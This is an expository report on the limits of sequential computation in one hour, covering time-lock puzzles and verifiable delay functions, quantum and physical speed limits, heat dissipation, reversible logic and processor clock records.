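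One use is a public lottery in which each participant submits a number and the draw depends on all of them. The last to submit could try many numbers and send one that wins. To prevent this, the organisers can run the combined numbers through an hour-long chain, so the last participant cannot learn what any choice would produce before entries close.

In 2018 Benjamin Wesolowski found a short public check for repeated squaring. In the example with N = 77, the solver announces 16. The checker then picks a random prime, such as 3, and asks for 2³⁴¹ modulo 77, where 341 is 1,024 divided by 3, rounded down. The solver returns 46. Because the division left a remainder of 1, the checker computes 46³ × 2¹ modulo 77. Since 46³ leaves a remainder of 8, the result is 8 × 2 = 16, which matches the solver's answer.

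With a prime of a few dozen digits, the check takes a few hundred multiplications, however long the chain was. To pass it with a wrong answer, the solver would have to extract a root of unpredictable degree modulo N, and nobody knows how to do that without the prime factors of N. Preparing the reply takes a lot of extra work, but it can be divided efficiently among processors.

### Why an iterated random function has no shortcut

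The claim that repeated squaring must be done one step after another rests on an unproven assumption about algebra. The same claim can be proved for repeated use of the idealised scrambling rule that Blocki and colleagues studied, which has random outputs and which we call H. *Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2013) gave an earlier, simpler proof for ordinary computers. A solver may send H any number of questions in one round, but must send them all before it sees the answers.

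Suppose the outputs have 256 bits, and call a series of questions a chain if each contains the answer to the one before. For the longest chain to grow by two links in a single round, the solver would have to send one question and, in that round or earlier, a second question containing the answer to the first. But H generates that answer at random only after both questions have been sent, so the chance of a match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for any given pair.

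A solver that asks 10³⁰ questions in total makes at most 10⁶⁰ such pairs. The chance that even one of them matches is below 10⁻¹⁶. Barring that accident, the longest chain grows by at most one link per round, and a chain of a million links takes a million rounds. The solver could skip the final question and guess its answer, but the odds are just as bad. (The published proof also counts an answer that turns up in the middle of a longer question, which weakens the bound slightly.)

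The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about P and NC, because it counts only rounds of questions and allows the solver unlimited computation between rounds. It also holds if the solver asks a great many questions before the puzzle arrives. Every question in the chain begins with the puzzle's text, so a solver who could not predict the text will not have asked any of them.

Like the proof by Blocki and colleagues, this one does not cover real scrambling rules such as SHA-256. Mahmoody and colleagues say only that it seems reasonable to conjecture that such rules are highly sequential. The obstacle to proving that squaring has no large shortcut also applies to SHA-256.

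### Making a chain longer than the maker's own work

Random functions, unlike squaring, give the puzzle's maker no secret shortcut. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011) that this is unavoidable. Suppose the maker queries H 1,000 times while preparing a puzzle, and an honest solver must query it a million times in sequence. An attacker runs the honest solver's program but invents random answers in place of H's, which takes no rounds. The attacker then queries H on all the inputs that came up, in one round, corrects the invented answers and runs the program again.

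An invented answer does harm only if the maker asked the same question, because no other part of H affected the puzzle. The attacker permanently corrects each harmful answer at the end of its run, so at most 1,000 runs can go wrong. In the others, the program works as it would with the real H. An attacker who stops at a random point within 100,000 rounds fails at most 1% more often than the honest solver. A more elaborate attack needs only 1,000 rounds. The puzzle therefore takes no more rounds to solve than the number of questions the maker asked to create it.

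The maker can still save time by working in parallel. The same paper describes a puzzle whose maker chooses a million random strings, computes H on all of them at once, and hides each string with H's output for the one before. A solver has to uncover the strings in order, one per round. The maker does as much total work as the solver but can finish it in a single round.

A solver can also use a random function to show that time has passed. In the 2013 scheme, the solver computes a large web of values, each by applying H to several earlier ones, and publishes a short fingerprint of the whole web. The checker inspects a few values at random, which almost certainly exposes a solver who faked many of them. If only a few are fake, the honest values still contain a long chain, because the web is built so that removing a small part leaves most of its depth.

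### Quantum computers and algebraic shortcuts

A quantum computer can send H a *superposition*, a single question that combines many possible questions. This lets it search an unsorted list in about the square root of the usual number of steps. The proof above needs repair for quantum computers, because it relies on a list of the questions asked so far, and looking at a superposition to record it would disturb it.

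In 2018 Mark Zhandry devised a way to keep the record in quantum form. *On the Compressed-Oracle Technique, and Post-Quantum Security of Proofs of Sequential Work* (Chung, Fehr and colleagues, 2021) used his method to show that the classical reasoning applies almost unchanged to quantum solvers. Finding a chain of q links in fewer than q rounds stays hard, even with many quantum questions in each round. Blocki and colleagues reached the same conclusion. *On the (Im)possibility of Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Afshar, Chung and colleagues) proved that a quantum solver allowed one round too few almost certainly fails to solve the 2011 puzzle with the hidden strings.

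Repeated squaring has no such protection. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, lets a large quantum computer find the period at which the powers of a number repeat in modular arithmetic. For powers of 2 modulo 77, the true period is 30, a divisor of the 60 in the maker's shortcut. Dividing 1,024 by 30 leaves a remainder of 4, as before, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The quantum computer recovers the maker's secret and skips the squarings rather than doing them faster.

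Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with under a million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. A chip that did each squaring in one nanosecond would finish LCS35 in 22 hours, quite possibly before the quantum computer had factored N. But once the quantum computer had the factors, it could solve every other puzzle with the same N almost at once.

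Algebra can also give ordinary parallel computers shortcuts. MinRoot, a delay function that Dmitry Khovratovich and others proposed in 2022, works modulo a prime p of about 255 bits. Each round adds two numbers and takes a fifth root of the sum. Computing the root takes about 250 successive squarings, while checking it takes three multiplications. Without the additions, a solver could merge all the roots into one power and reduce its exponent, as the maker of a time-lock puzzle does.

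*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024), by Biryukov, Fisch, Khovratovich and colleagues, showed that the squarings within a root do not have to run in sequence, contrary to the designers' assumption. The root of a product is the product of the roots, so a solver can store the fifth roots of small primes in advance and try to build the required root from them. For example, 47 is prime, but modulo 107, 4 × 47 equals 81, which is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3. The fifth root of 47 is therefore the fourth power of the root of 3, divided by the root of 4.

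A solver with parallel processors can test many multiples at once until one splits into small primes. This makes each root faster to compute but doesn't reduce the number of rounds, because each round starts with an addition that needs the root from the round before.

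## The quantum and gravitational ceiling: Lloyd's one-kilogram computer at brain mass

The fastest squaring circuits take about 20 nanoseconds per squaring, but a better chip could be faster. Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer of any design. His method gives 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ operations in an hour for the reference device. This total includes operations done in parallel. The number of sequential steps is far smaller, and the arguments for it are less secure.

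### The shortest possible step

A computer takes a step when some part of it changes to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the old one. In quantum mechanics, the time this takes depends on energy. The state of an isolated system is a combination of components with different energies. The phase of a component with energy E goes through E/h cycles per second, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system changes only because its components drift out of phase.

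The simplest blend has two equal components, one with zero energy and one with energy 2E, so the average energy is E. The first component never changes. The second completes half a cycle in h/4E seconds, which reverses its sign, and the blend is then perfectly distinguishable from the original. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that no other blend with the same average energy can get there sooner:

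t ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

Here ħ is h/2π, and energies count from the lowest the system can have.

The proof is short. Let pₙ be the share of the component with energy Eₙ. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state is S = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), and the two states are perfectly distinguishable when S = 0. The real part of S is the sum of the terms pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and the imaginary part is minus the sum of the terms pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). For every x ≥ 0,

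cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

We set x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and add up the components. When S = 0, the weighted cosines and the weighted sines each add up to 0, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t is at least πħ/(2E).

An earlier bound used the spread of a system's energies instead of the average. It did not rule out that a system with modest average energy and an enormous spread could change arbitrarily fast. Lloyd notes that some real systems reach the average-energy limit: the nuclear spins in certain small quantum computers flip in exactly the minimum time for their energy. The spins are slow only because that energy is tiny.

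### From energy to total work

By E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it went into computing, the Margolus–Levitin theorem would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The 1.4 kg reference device contains 1.26 × 10¹⁷ joules, about the yield of a 30-megaton bomb. That would allow 7.6 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, or 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ in an hour.

A long chain gets only half of this because it has to pass through many different states, whereas the two-component blend swings back and forth between the same two. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system can pass through a long series of different states at a rate of at most 2E/h, which for the reference device is 1.4 × 10⁵⁴ states in the hour.

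The device's volume doesn't lower the figure. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* combines the theorem with the fact that too much energy in too small a space collapses into a black hole. For 1.3 litres, his formula allows about 10⁷⁷ operations per second, but reaching that rate would take roughly ten times the mass of the Earth, so a 1.4-kilogram device has far too little energy to approach this limit.

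These operations need not follow one another. If a device divides its energy equally among N logic gates, each gate has E/N to work with and runs N times slower, so the total stays the same. The length of the chain that one gate can run depends entirely on how much of the energy that gate receives:

| Gates sharing the energy | Time per step | Steps per gate in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵¹ s | 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ |
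| 41 million | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ s | 6.7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 2.9 × 10³¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 9.3 × 10²² |

The top row has the longest chain because a single gate gets all the energy, but it isn't a reliable answer to the one-hour question. Each step would be about 40 million times shorter than the *Planck time*, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and no existing theory describes what happens on that scale.

### Counting Planck times

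The Planck time, √(ħG/c⁵), combines the constants of quantum mechanics, gravity and relativity. *Will we ever quantize the centers of mass of heavy systems?* (2026) explains its importance through the requirements for a clock that fine. A clock must be smaller than the distance light travels in the interval it measures, because otherwise its parts could not coordinate in time. To measure one second, for example, it must be much smaller than the distance to the Moon. A finer clock also needs more energy, since something in it must change within the interval. A clock that measured intervals shorter than the Planck time would need so much energy in so small a space that it would collapse into a black hole.

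One hour contains 6.7 × 10⁴⁶ Planck times. If no step can be shorter than one Planck time, that is the most sequential steps any device can take in an hour, whatever its mass. This limit is unproven, because nobody has shown that time comes in smallest units, and physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. The Planck time marks the scale at which the known theories can no longer be used together.

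The first well-known limit of this kind did not include gravity. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system can process more than Mc²/h bits per second, which is about 10⁴⁷ per gram, or 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ for the reference device. He treated information as energy levels and assumed that the uncertainty principle limits how finely a measurement of a given length can distinguish them. Lloyd reports that critics rejected this derivation for misreading the principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that energy can be measured precisely in a short time. Changing from one distinguishable state to another does take time. Critics also objected that Bremermann overlooked that different states can have the same energy. Margolus and Levitin add that limits like his apply to communicating bits, not to the rate at which a system changes state. Lloyd's limit is only four times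 Bremermann's, so the correction changed the number little.

Bremermann meant his limit to hold for both serial and parallel machines. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, objected that a serial processor also has to pass signals across its own width, which must be larger than that of a black hole of the same mass. More mass allows faster quantum changes but makes the processor wider. The fastest serial processor would therefore weigh about 55 micrograms and take roughly 10⁴³ steps per second, or about one per Planck time. Heavier ones are slower. By the same formula, a processor that used all 1.4 kilograms as a single unit would need at least 3.5 × 10⁻³⁶ seconds per step and could take about 10³⁹ steps in the hour. Only a part of the device weighing about 55 micrograms could therefore reach the Planck-time rate, and the rest of the mass would add no sequential steps.

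### A stricter count from clocks

Ng, in *From computation to black holes and space-time foam*, gives a much lower figure. Quantum uncertainty makes any free object's position spread out over time, and light objects spread faster than heavy ones. A clock accurate to a time t has to stay localised to within the distance light travels in t, because otherwise the light that reads it arrives at an uncertain moment. For a clock of mass m running for a time T, this requires

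t ≥ √(ħT/mc²)

For a 1.4-kilogram device running for one hour, the shortest possible tick is 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, which allows 2 × 10²⁷ ticks in the hour. Having parts of the device take turns doesn't shorten the tick, because a part with a tenth of the mass running for a tenth of the time has the same minimum tick.

Ng seems to apply the formula too broadly by extending it to any information processor. The argument concerns a freely floating clock that something outside reads at every tick. The parts of a computer can hold one another in place, and nobody needs to read the result until the hour is over.

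Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, proved that if a computer's control system meets his definition of classical, the rate at which it applies gates in sequence grows only as the square root of its power. In his example, a puck slides along a track, and the machine applies the next gate each time the puck has moved by its own length. The puck's energy grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the gate rate takes four times the power. If the control system uses suitable quantum states, the rate can grow almost in proportion to power. Woods gives a theoretical design that does this, but nobody has built one. Without quantum control, a device could not come close to the sequential speed in the table above for the same energy.

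### Memory, and why the machine is parallel

A long chain of steps usually needs some memory as well as speed. A system with 2ⁿ distinguishable states can store n bits. To find the maximum memory, Lloyd assumes that all the matter turns into radiation and counts the states available to that much energy in that volume. One kilogram in one litre gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. This limit grows as the three-quarter power of the energy and the quarter power of the volume, so it is 2.9 × 10³¹ bits for the reference device, or about a million bits for every atom in a silicon device of the same mass. The radiation would be at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion.

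If all the bits share the energy equally, as in the last row of the table, each flips 2.6 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Between flips, light travels only about a hundredth of a nanometre, a tenth of the width of an atom. Light takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the whole device, and in that time every bit flips about 12 billion times. Signals are therefore too slow to coordinate the whole device at each flip, and it can only work as a huge number of nearly independent computers. A chain of steps that stays in one spot could have 9.3 × 10²² steps in the hour, but one that crosses the device at every step could have only 8 trillion.

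Compressing the device makes its bits flip faster and gives its signals less far to go. The net effect is to make it less parallel, but only slowly. By Lloyd's formulas, the number of flips per crossing falls as the fourth root of the device's width, so a device ten thousand times narrower would still be a tenth as parallel. A bit takes about as long to flip as a signal takes to get around only when the matter collapses into a black hole. Every bit can then affect every other within about one step, so the computation is fully serial. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) calls the black hole the ultimate serial computer.

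### A black hole that lasts an hour

Black holes lose mass by emitting Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it quickly. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole lasts about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, so a 1.4-kilogram hole would last about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Each of its bits would flip once every 10⁻³⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ times in a row before the hole evaporated. In an hour, ordinary atoms running at Lloyd's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform about a thousand times as many sequential operations.

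Reilly and Lloyd give a black hole's lifetime as 5120πG²M³/ħc⁴, so a hole that lasts one hour must weigh about 3,500 tonnes. The true figure is probably higher, because a hole that small is hot enough to emit many kinds of particle and so loses mass faster. With the particle counts that Lloyd used in 2000, the mass is between 13,000 and 27,000 tonnes. Even a 3,500-tonne hole would release the energy of 75 million one-megaton bombs within the hour.

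If physicists are right that black hole evaporation preserves information, the result of the computation leaves in the radiation. Nobody could begin to extract it until half the hole's lifetime had passed, and they would have to measure all the radiation emitted up to then. Reilly and Lloyd doubt that this could work in practice. A hole performs vastly more operations than it has bits, so errors would fill its memory unless they were extremely rare. For a 1.4-kilogram hole, their formula allows about one error in 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations. They also cite arguments that unscrambling the radiation may be as hard as breaking a strong code.

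Relativity offers another way to gain computing time. In the twin paradox, a traveller who speeds away and comes back has aged less than the twin who stayed at home, so a computer left at home would have worked for longer than the traveller waited. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculated that a user who accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity for an hour gains about two microseconds of extra computing. Harder acceleration gains more, but an accelerating observer experiences empty space as hot, and the heat eventually destroys the user. This does not lengthen the hour in the report's question, which is measured on the device's own clock.

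### Heat

The calculation so far assumes a computer that makes no mistakes. A real one has to correct its errors, which means erasing the faulty bits, and erasing a bit releases heat (Landauer's principle). Lloyd supposes that his one-litre machine radiates its errors away at the temperature of its own memory. Its surface could then radiate them fast enough only if fewer than about one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the machine, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

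At that rate, the machine would go through its entire mass-energy every quarter of a nanosecond. Scaled to the reference device, the energy flow is about 5 × 10²⁶ watts, which in an hour would use up the energy in 20 billion tonnes of matter. To run for an hour on the energy in its own 1.4 kilograms, the device would need an error rate about fifteen trillion times lower still. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

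### Jordan's objection: energy alone sets no speed limit

In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), Levitin and Toffoli proved that the best bound combining average energy with energy spread cannot be improved. Levitin called the limit "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light" in Physics Today's *the ultimate speed limit for computers*. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), Jordan accepted the theorem, which limits how fast a system can move between perfectly distinguishable states, but showed that a step of a computation need not be such a move. The theorem therefore does not limit computation in the way people had assumed.

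Jordan's counterexample builds on a design by Richard Feynman. An ordinary computer keeps a counter that points to the current step of its program. In Jordan's machine the counter is a quantum wave spread over many steps. The machine's state combines the counter at step 1,000 and the data after 1,000 gates with the counter at step 1,001 and the data after 1,001 gates, and so on. Advancing one step shifts the wave by a tiny fraction of its width, so the states before and after are nearly the same. The machine reaches a state fully distinguishable from its starting state only when the wave has moved by about its own width.

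Suppose the program has G gates and the wave is about G steps wide. If the machine adds idle steps before and after the program, the wave can start entirely on the first set and finish on the second. It then passes through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is. When each gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their timings are all tied to the same wave. In Jordan's worked example, with 2G idle steps at each end, a final measurement has at least an 88% probability of finding all G gates completed.

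A broad wave also has very little energy, and steps per second per joule grow in proportion to G, so no formula of the form "operations per second ≤ constant × energy" can hold for all quantum computers. Sinitsyn (2017) made the same point in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, using a single quantum bit that computes by passing through states that are not fully distinguishable.

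The objection does not provide a way to build an unlimited computer. With interactions of fixed strength, Jordan's first machine slows down as its program gets longer, while an improved version runs at a constant speed and needs less and less energy. It could run ever faster at constant energy only if the forces between its parts grew with the length of the program. Jordan leaves open whether a machine could have unbounded speed with both its energy and its interactions bounded, and whether such low-energy machines could correct for noise. The heat problem above suggests that correcting for noise matters a great deal.

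What survives is a limit based on distance. If a device can pack at most ρ quantum bits into a unit of volume, and signals travel at speed v, then neighbouring bits are about ρ^(−1/3) apart. An operation that involves two of them takes at least

t ≈ ρ^(−1/3)/v

and one that involves bits in distant parts of the device takes longer. With Lloyd's maximum memory of 2.9 × 10³¹ bits in 1.3 litres, neighbouring bits are 3.5 trillionths of a metre apart, and light crosses the gap in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. That allows 3 × 10²³ successive steps in the hour, only about three times the 9.3 × 10²² that the energy argument gave for the same device. The two agree because both the spacing of the bits and their flipping rate depend on the wavelength of the radiation that stores them.

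This limit applies to a machine that uses all its memory, since a device that stored fewer bits could pack them closer together and take shorter steps. Finding the absolute limit would require knowing how densely information can be packed. Gravity is thought to cap the information in a region at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. Jordan doubts that this cap can validly be combined with the speed of light to get a maximum clock speed, because bits may not have definite locations at that density. The same doubt applies to the figure of 6.7 × 10⁴⁶ steps, which also relies on distances and signal times at a scale where nobody knows whether they keep their usual meaning.

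## What ordinary matter allows: switching speed, signal delay, heat and today's clocks

Lloyd's fastest machine would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. A device that stays solid for an hour has to compute with *ordinary matter*, meaning matter held together by chemical bonds. Lloyd estimates that a bit in such matter can change about 10¹⁵ times per second, or once per femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). At that rate, a single chain of sequential steps would reach about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps in an hour.

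### Electronvolts and femtoseconds

The estimate follows from the energies that hold solids together, which are measured in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Breaking a bond between two silicon atoms takes about 2.3 electronvolts, and freeing an electron to carry current through a silicon crystal takes about 1.1. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, h/4E, a change that uses one electronvolt takes at least 1.03 femtoseconds, and one that uses the energy of a silicon bond takes at least 0.45 femtoseconds.

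Much faster steps would need more energy than the bonds can withstand. The inner electrons of heavy atoms have thousands of times more energy than the electrons in bonds, and could in principle change state thousands of times faster. But knocking one out of place releases X-rays and fast electrons, which damage the surrounding material. Ordinary matter is slow compared with Lloyd's ultimate machine because nearly all its energy is in the form of mass. The mass of one silicon atom is equivalent to 26 billion electronvolts, only a few of which are available for chemical changes.

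In *The speed limit of optoelectronics*, Ossiander, Golyari and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit by another method. They used an ultraviolet pulse to free electrons in lithium fluoride, a transparent crystal, within about a femtosecond. They then pushed the electrons with the electric field of a visible laser pulse and measured the resulting current.

A laser pulse short enough to free electrons this quickly has to contain a wide range of energies, so the electrons also start with a wide range. In a crystal, the allowed energies form bands with gaps between them. When the laser field was strong, some electrons jumped into a second band, where they moved in the opposite direction and degraded the signal. In the team's simulation, moving 7.5% of the electrons into higher bands cut the signal by up to 17%. Lithium fluoride has an unusually wide band (6.2 electronvolts), so its electrons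 can gain a lot of energy before they jump. Ossiander and colleagues concluded that solid devices could process signals at up to about one petahertz, or 10¹⁵ cycles per second. Joachim Burgdörfer, a member of the team, expects practical chips to stay well below that.

Jordan's objection to the Margolus–Levitin limit applies here too, so a femtosecond is not a proven minimum for a step. Signals between bits still can't travel faster than light, which takes 0.8 attoseconds (thousandths of a femtosecond) to cross the 0.235 nanometres between neighbouring silicon atoms. That would allow 4.6 × 10²¹ steps in the hour, over a thousand times more than Lloyd's figure. Nobody knows how to build a solid machine that is faster than Lloyd's figure allows.

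### How much memory a fast chain can use

Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond. If each femtosecond step has to fetch something from memory, the signal must travel there and back, so the memory can be at most 0.15 micrometres away. A ball of silicon with that radius contains about 700 million atoms, which could store about 90 megabytes at one bit per atom. The rest of the device's 3 × 10²⁵ atoms are too far away to reach within one step.

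Slower steps can reach more. The volume within reach grows as the cube of the time, so a step ten times longer has access to a thousand times as much memory:

| Time per step | Farthest data | Atoms within reach | Steps in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 0.15 micrometres | 7 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 picosecond | 0.15 millimetres | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 picoseconds | 1.5 centimetres | 7 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
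| 0.45 nanoseconds | 6.8 centimetres (the whole device) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹² |

The last row assumes that a processor at the centre of a spherical device fetches data from the edge, which takes as long as sending one signal across the whole device. A machine can save some of this time by moving the computation to the data instead of bringing the data back. Two random points in the device are about 7 centimetres apart on average, so each move would take 0.23 nanoseconds and about 16 trillion moves would fit in an hour.

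Selecting one bit among 700 million adds to the delay from distance, because it takes about 30 two-way switches in sequence, or 30 femtoseconds if each takes one femtosecond. A chain that looks up an arbitrary nearby bit at every step could therefore take only about 10¹⁷ steps in the hour. Reaching the full 3.6 × 10¹⁸ requires a chain that works on a few bits already in place. Even if that chain could read a new bit at every step, it would read only one in eight million of the bits the device could hold.

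Signals in real circuits also travel more slowly than light in empty space. Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics*, simulated the signals that a light pulse sends along a gold wire 50 nanometres wide. The signals travelled at 35% of the speed of light and weakened along the way. At that speed, the number of atoms within reach falls from 700 million to about 30 million. The simulated antenna was 200 nanometres long, so a signal travelling as fast as it did on the wire would take nearly two femtoseconds to cross it.

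### Why the giant Rule 110 table loses

The largest table that fits in the device skips 26 rows of Rule 110 per lookup. In a silicon device, it uses about a quarter of the atoms, which would form a ball 6.7 centimetres across. A processor at the centre would wait up to 0.22 nanoseconds for an answer from the edge.

Computing the same 26 rows directly takes 52 layers of gates, or 52 femtoseconds at one femtosecond per layer. Getting one answer from the table takes about 4,000 times as long, enough time for the gates to compute more than 100,000 rows. Distance does not slow the gates in the same way, because a Rule 110 cell needs only its immediate neighbours, which can be a few nanometres away.

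Signals travel less far in a smaller table. The table that skips eight rows would fit in a ball less than 0.2 micrometres across, and light could travel from the centre to the edge and back in about half a femtosecond. But selecting an entry takes more switches in sequence than direct computation takes layers of gates, so in this device the table is slower at every size unless a switch is faster than a gate.

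### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out which operations must release heat. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The gate has lost the information about which pair it was. The laws of physics don't merge different states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and in practice it ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. For each bit erased at temperature T, the heat is at least

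k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A NOT gate has no such minimum, because its input can always be recovered from its output.

Most physicists and philosophers accept Landauer's principle, and experiments support it, though some dispute the argument behind it. In 2012 a French and German team measured the heat from erasing a single bit, and in 2016 another team flipped a tiny magnet using only 44% more energy than the minimum. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, first published in Japanese in 2018, gives the energy of a switch in a modern chip as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times Landauer's minimum.

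If a femtosecond chain erases 1,000 bits at every step, it gives off 2.9 milliwatts at Landauer's minimum. That is less than a small indicator light uses, but the heat leaves through a tiny surface. If the chain fills the whole ball that its signals can reach, 0.3 micrometres across, about 10 billion watts pass through each square metre of the ball's surface. That is about 160 times the 63 million watts per square metre at the surface of the Sun.

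The speck would not be as hot as the Sun, though. The Sun's surface loses its heat by shining, while a speck inside a crystal loses heat by conduction, in every direction. For a ball of radius r that gives off power P inside a large block of material, the temperature rise is P/(4πκr), where κ measures how well the material conducts heat. For silicon, κ is about 150 watts per metre per degree. The results depend on how much energy the chain loses for each bit:

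| Energy lost per bit | Power | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 2.9 milliwatts | 10 degrees |
| One electronvolt | 160 milliwatts | 570 degrees |
| A present-day switch | 10 watts | 35,000 degrees |

The formula somewhat understates the temperature rise, because heat spreads less easily through silicon over such short distances. Erasing a bit quickly also takes more energy than Landauer's minimum, and the extra energy is inversely proportional to the time allowed. Heat still does not rule out a single chain of femtosecond steps that erases 1,000 bits per step, but the chain would need switches that waste far less energy than today's. Packing the same 1,000 bits into 1,000 atoms would make the heating nearly a hundred times worse.

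Heat limits the total amount of computation far more than the length of a single chain. With a kilowatt of cooling, the device could run about 350,000 of these chains side by side at Landauer's minimum, using only a tiny fraction of its atoms. Rule 110 needs much more cooling. At two femtoseconds per row, an hour allows 1.8 × 10¹⁸ rows, but computing one cell in the last row takes about 3 × 10³⁶ updates. If each update erased just one bit at that minimum, the device would have to shed 2.6 trillion watts, the output of about 2,600 large power stations.

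### Reversible logic and its costs

A computer can avoid Landauer's minimum by never discarding information. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. Two of the inputs pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the other two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, and the inputs can still be recovered from the outputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation.

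A reversible machine still needs energy to make each change, but it does not have to lose that energy. Lloyd describes a gate that takes energy from a store such as a battery and returns it after the operation. He notes that engineers have built such circuits and that they give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

The machine's main new problem is storing the bits it no longer erases. If a chain would have erased 1,000 bits per step, then at one bit per atom it would fill the 700 million atoms within a femtosecond's reach after 700,000 steps, less than a nanosecond into the hour. Bennett's solution is to copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the storage to its blank starting state. This doubles the running time but doesn't reduce the storage needed along the way.

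To save memory, the machine can clean up in stages. It computes one block of steps and saves the result, then uses that result to compute a second block. It then computes the first block again in reverse, which clears the saved result and frees the space. The machine does three blocks of work to advance two blocks. Bennett published a scheme in 1989 that repeats this process on larger and larger scales.

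With long runs of blocks between clean-ups, each scale nearly doubles the running time. For the chain above, three scales are enough to keep the records within reach for the whole hour. Clearing the records inside each block doubles the time again. The chain would therefore complete about 2 × 10¹⁷ useful steps instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁸, a sixteenfold reduction. The machine can avoid most of this slowdown if the chain's steps never merge two states and are as easy to undo as to do, because it can then clear each step's records immediately.

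The reversible circuits built so far also save less energy the faster they run, because the energy lost in an operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes. Even a reversible machine must produce some heat, because it has to erase its errors.

### Processor clocks

Real processors are much slower than the physics of solids allows. Intel's Core i9-13900KS was the first to reach 6 gigahertz as sold, according to SkatterBencher (2024), a website about running processors faster than their makers intend. At that speed a processor core runs 2.2 × 10¹³ cycles in an hour, compared with 1.8 × 10¹³ at 5 gigahertz. A core can typically do one simple addition per cycle when each addition needs the previous result, so these cycle counts are also counts of sequential steps. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is about 170,000 to 200,000 times higher.

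Today's processors can run more steps in an hour than the 8 trillion possible for a chain that crosses the reference device at every step, because a processor core is only a few millimetres wide. A chain that has to fetch data from main memory at every step loses this advantage, since one fetch typically takes 80 to 100 nanoseconds and only about 40 billion fit in an hour. Almost none of that delay comes from the speed of light, which would allow a round trip across the whole device in under one nanosecond.

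The highest clock speed on record is 9,206 megahertz. A Chinese enthusiast known as wytiwx reached it by cooling a hand-picked Intel chip with liquid helium (heise online, *Record clock speed*). Only one core had to reach that speed, and only briefly. If the core could have sustained it for an hour, it would have completed 3.3 × 10¹³ cycles. The record stood at 8,723 megahertz from 2014 to 2022 (Hofer 2026, *9206 MHz*), so it has risen by less than 6% since 2014.

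Clock speeds used to rise much faster. In the early 2000s Intel projected 10-gigahertz chips by 2011, according to TweakTown's *Intel Core i9-14900KF breaches 9.2 GHz*. Each generation of transistors was smaller than the last and worked at a lower voltage. A chip's power grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so the lower voltage offset the extra power that a faster clock needed.

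In the mid-2000s, chip supply voltages stopped falling much. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature the leak grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from its switch-on voltage. Below a supply of about one volt, chips either leaked too much or switched too slowly. Raising the clock speed then meant raising the voltage as well, so doubling the speed took roughly eight times the power. A processor that gives off 100 watts from one square centimetre has about a sixtieth of the heat flow per unit area at the Sun's surface. Because of this heat, manufacturers turned to adding cores.

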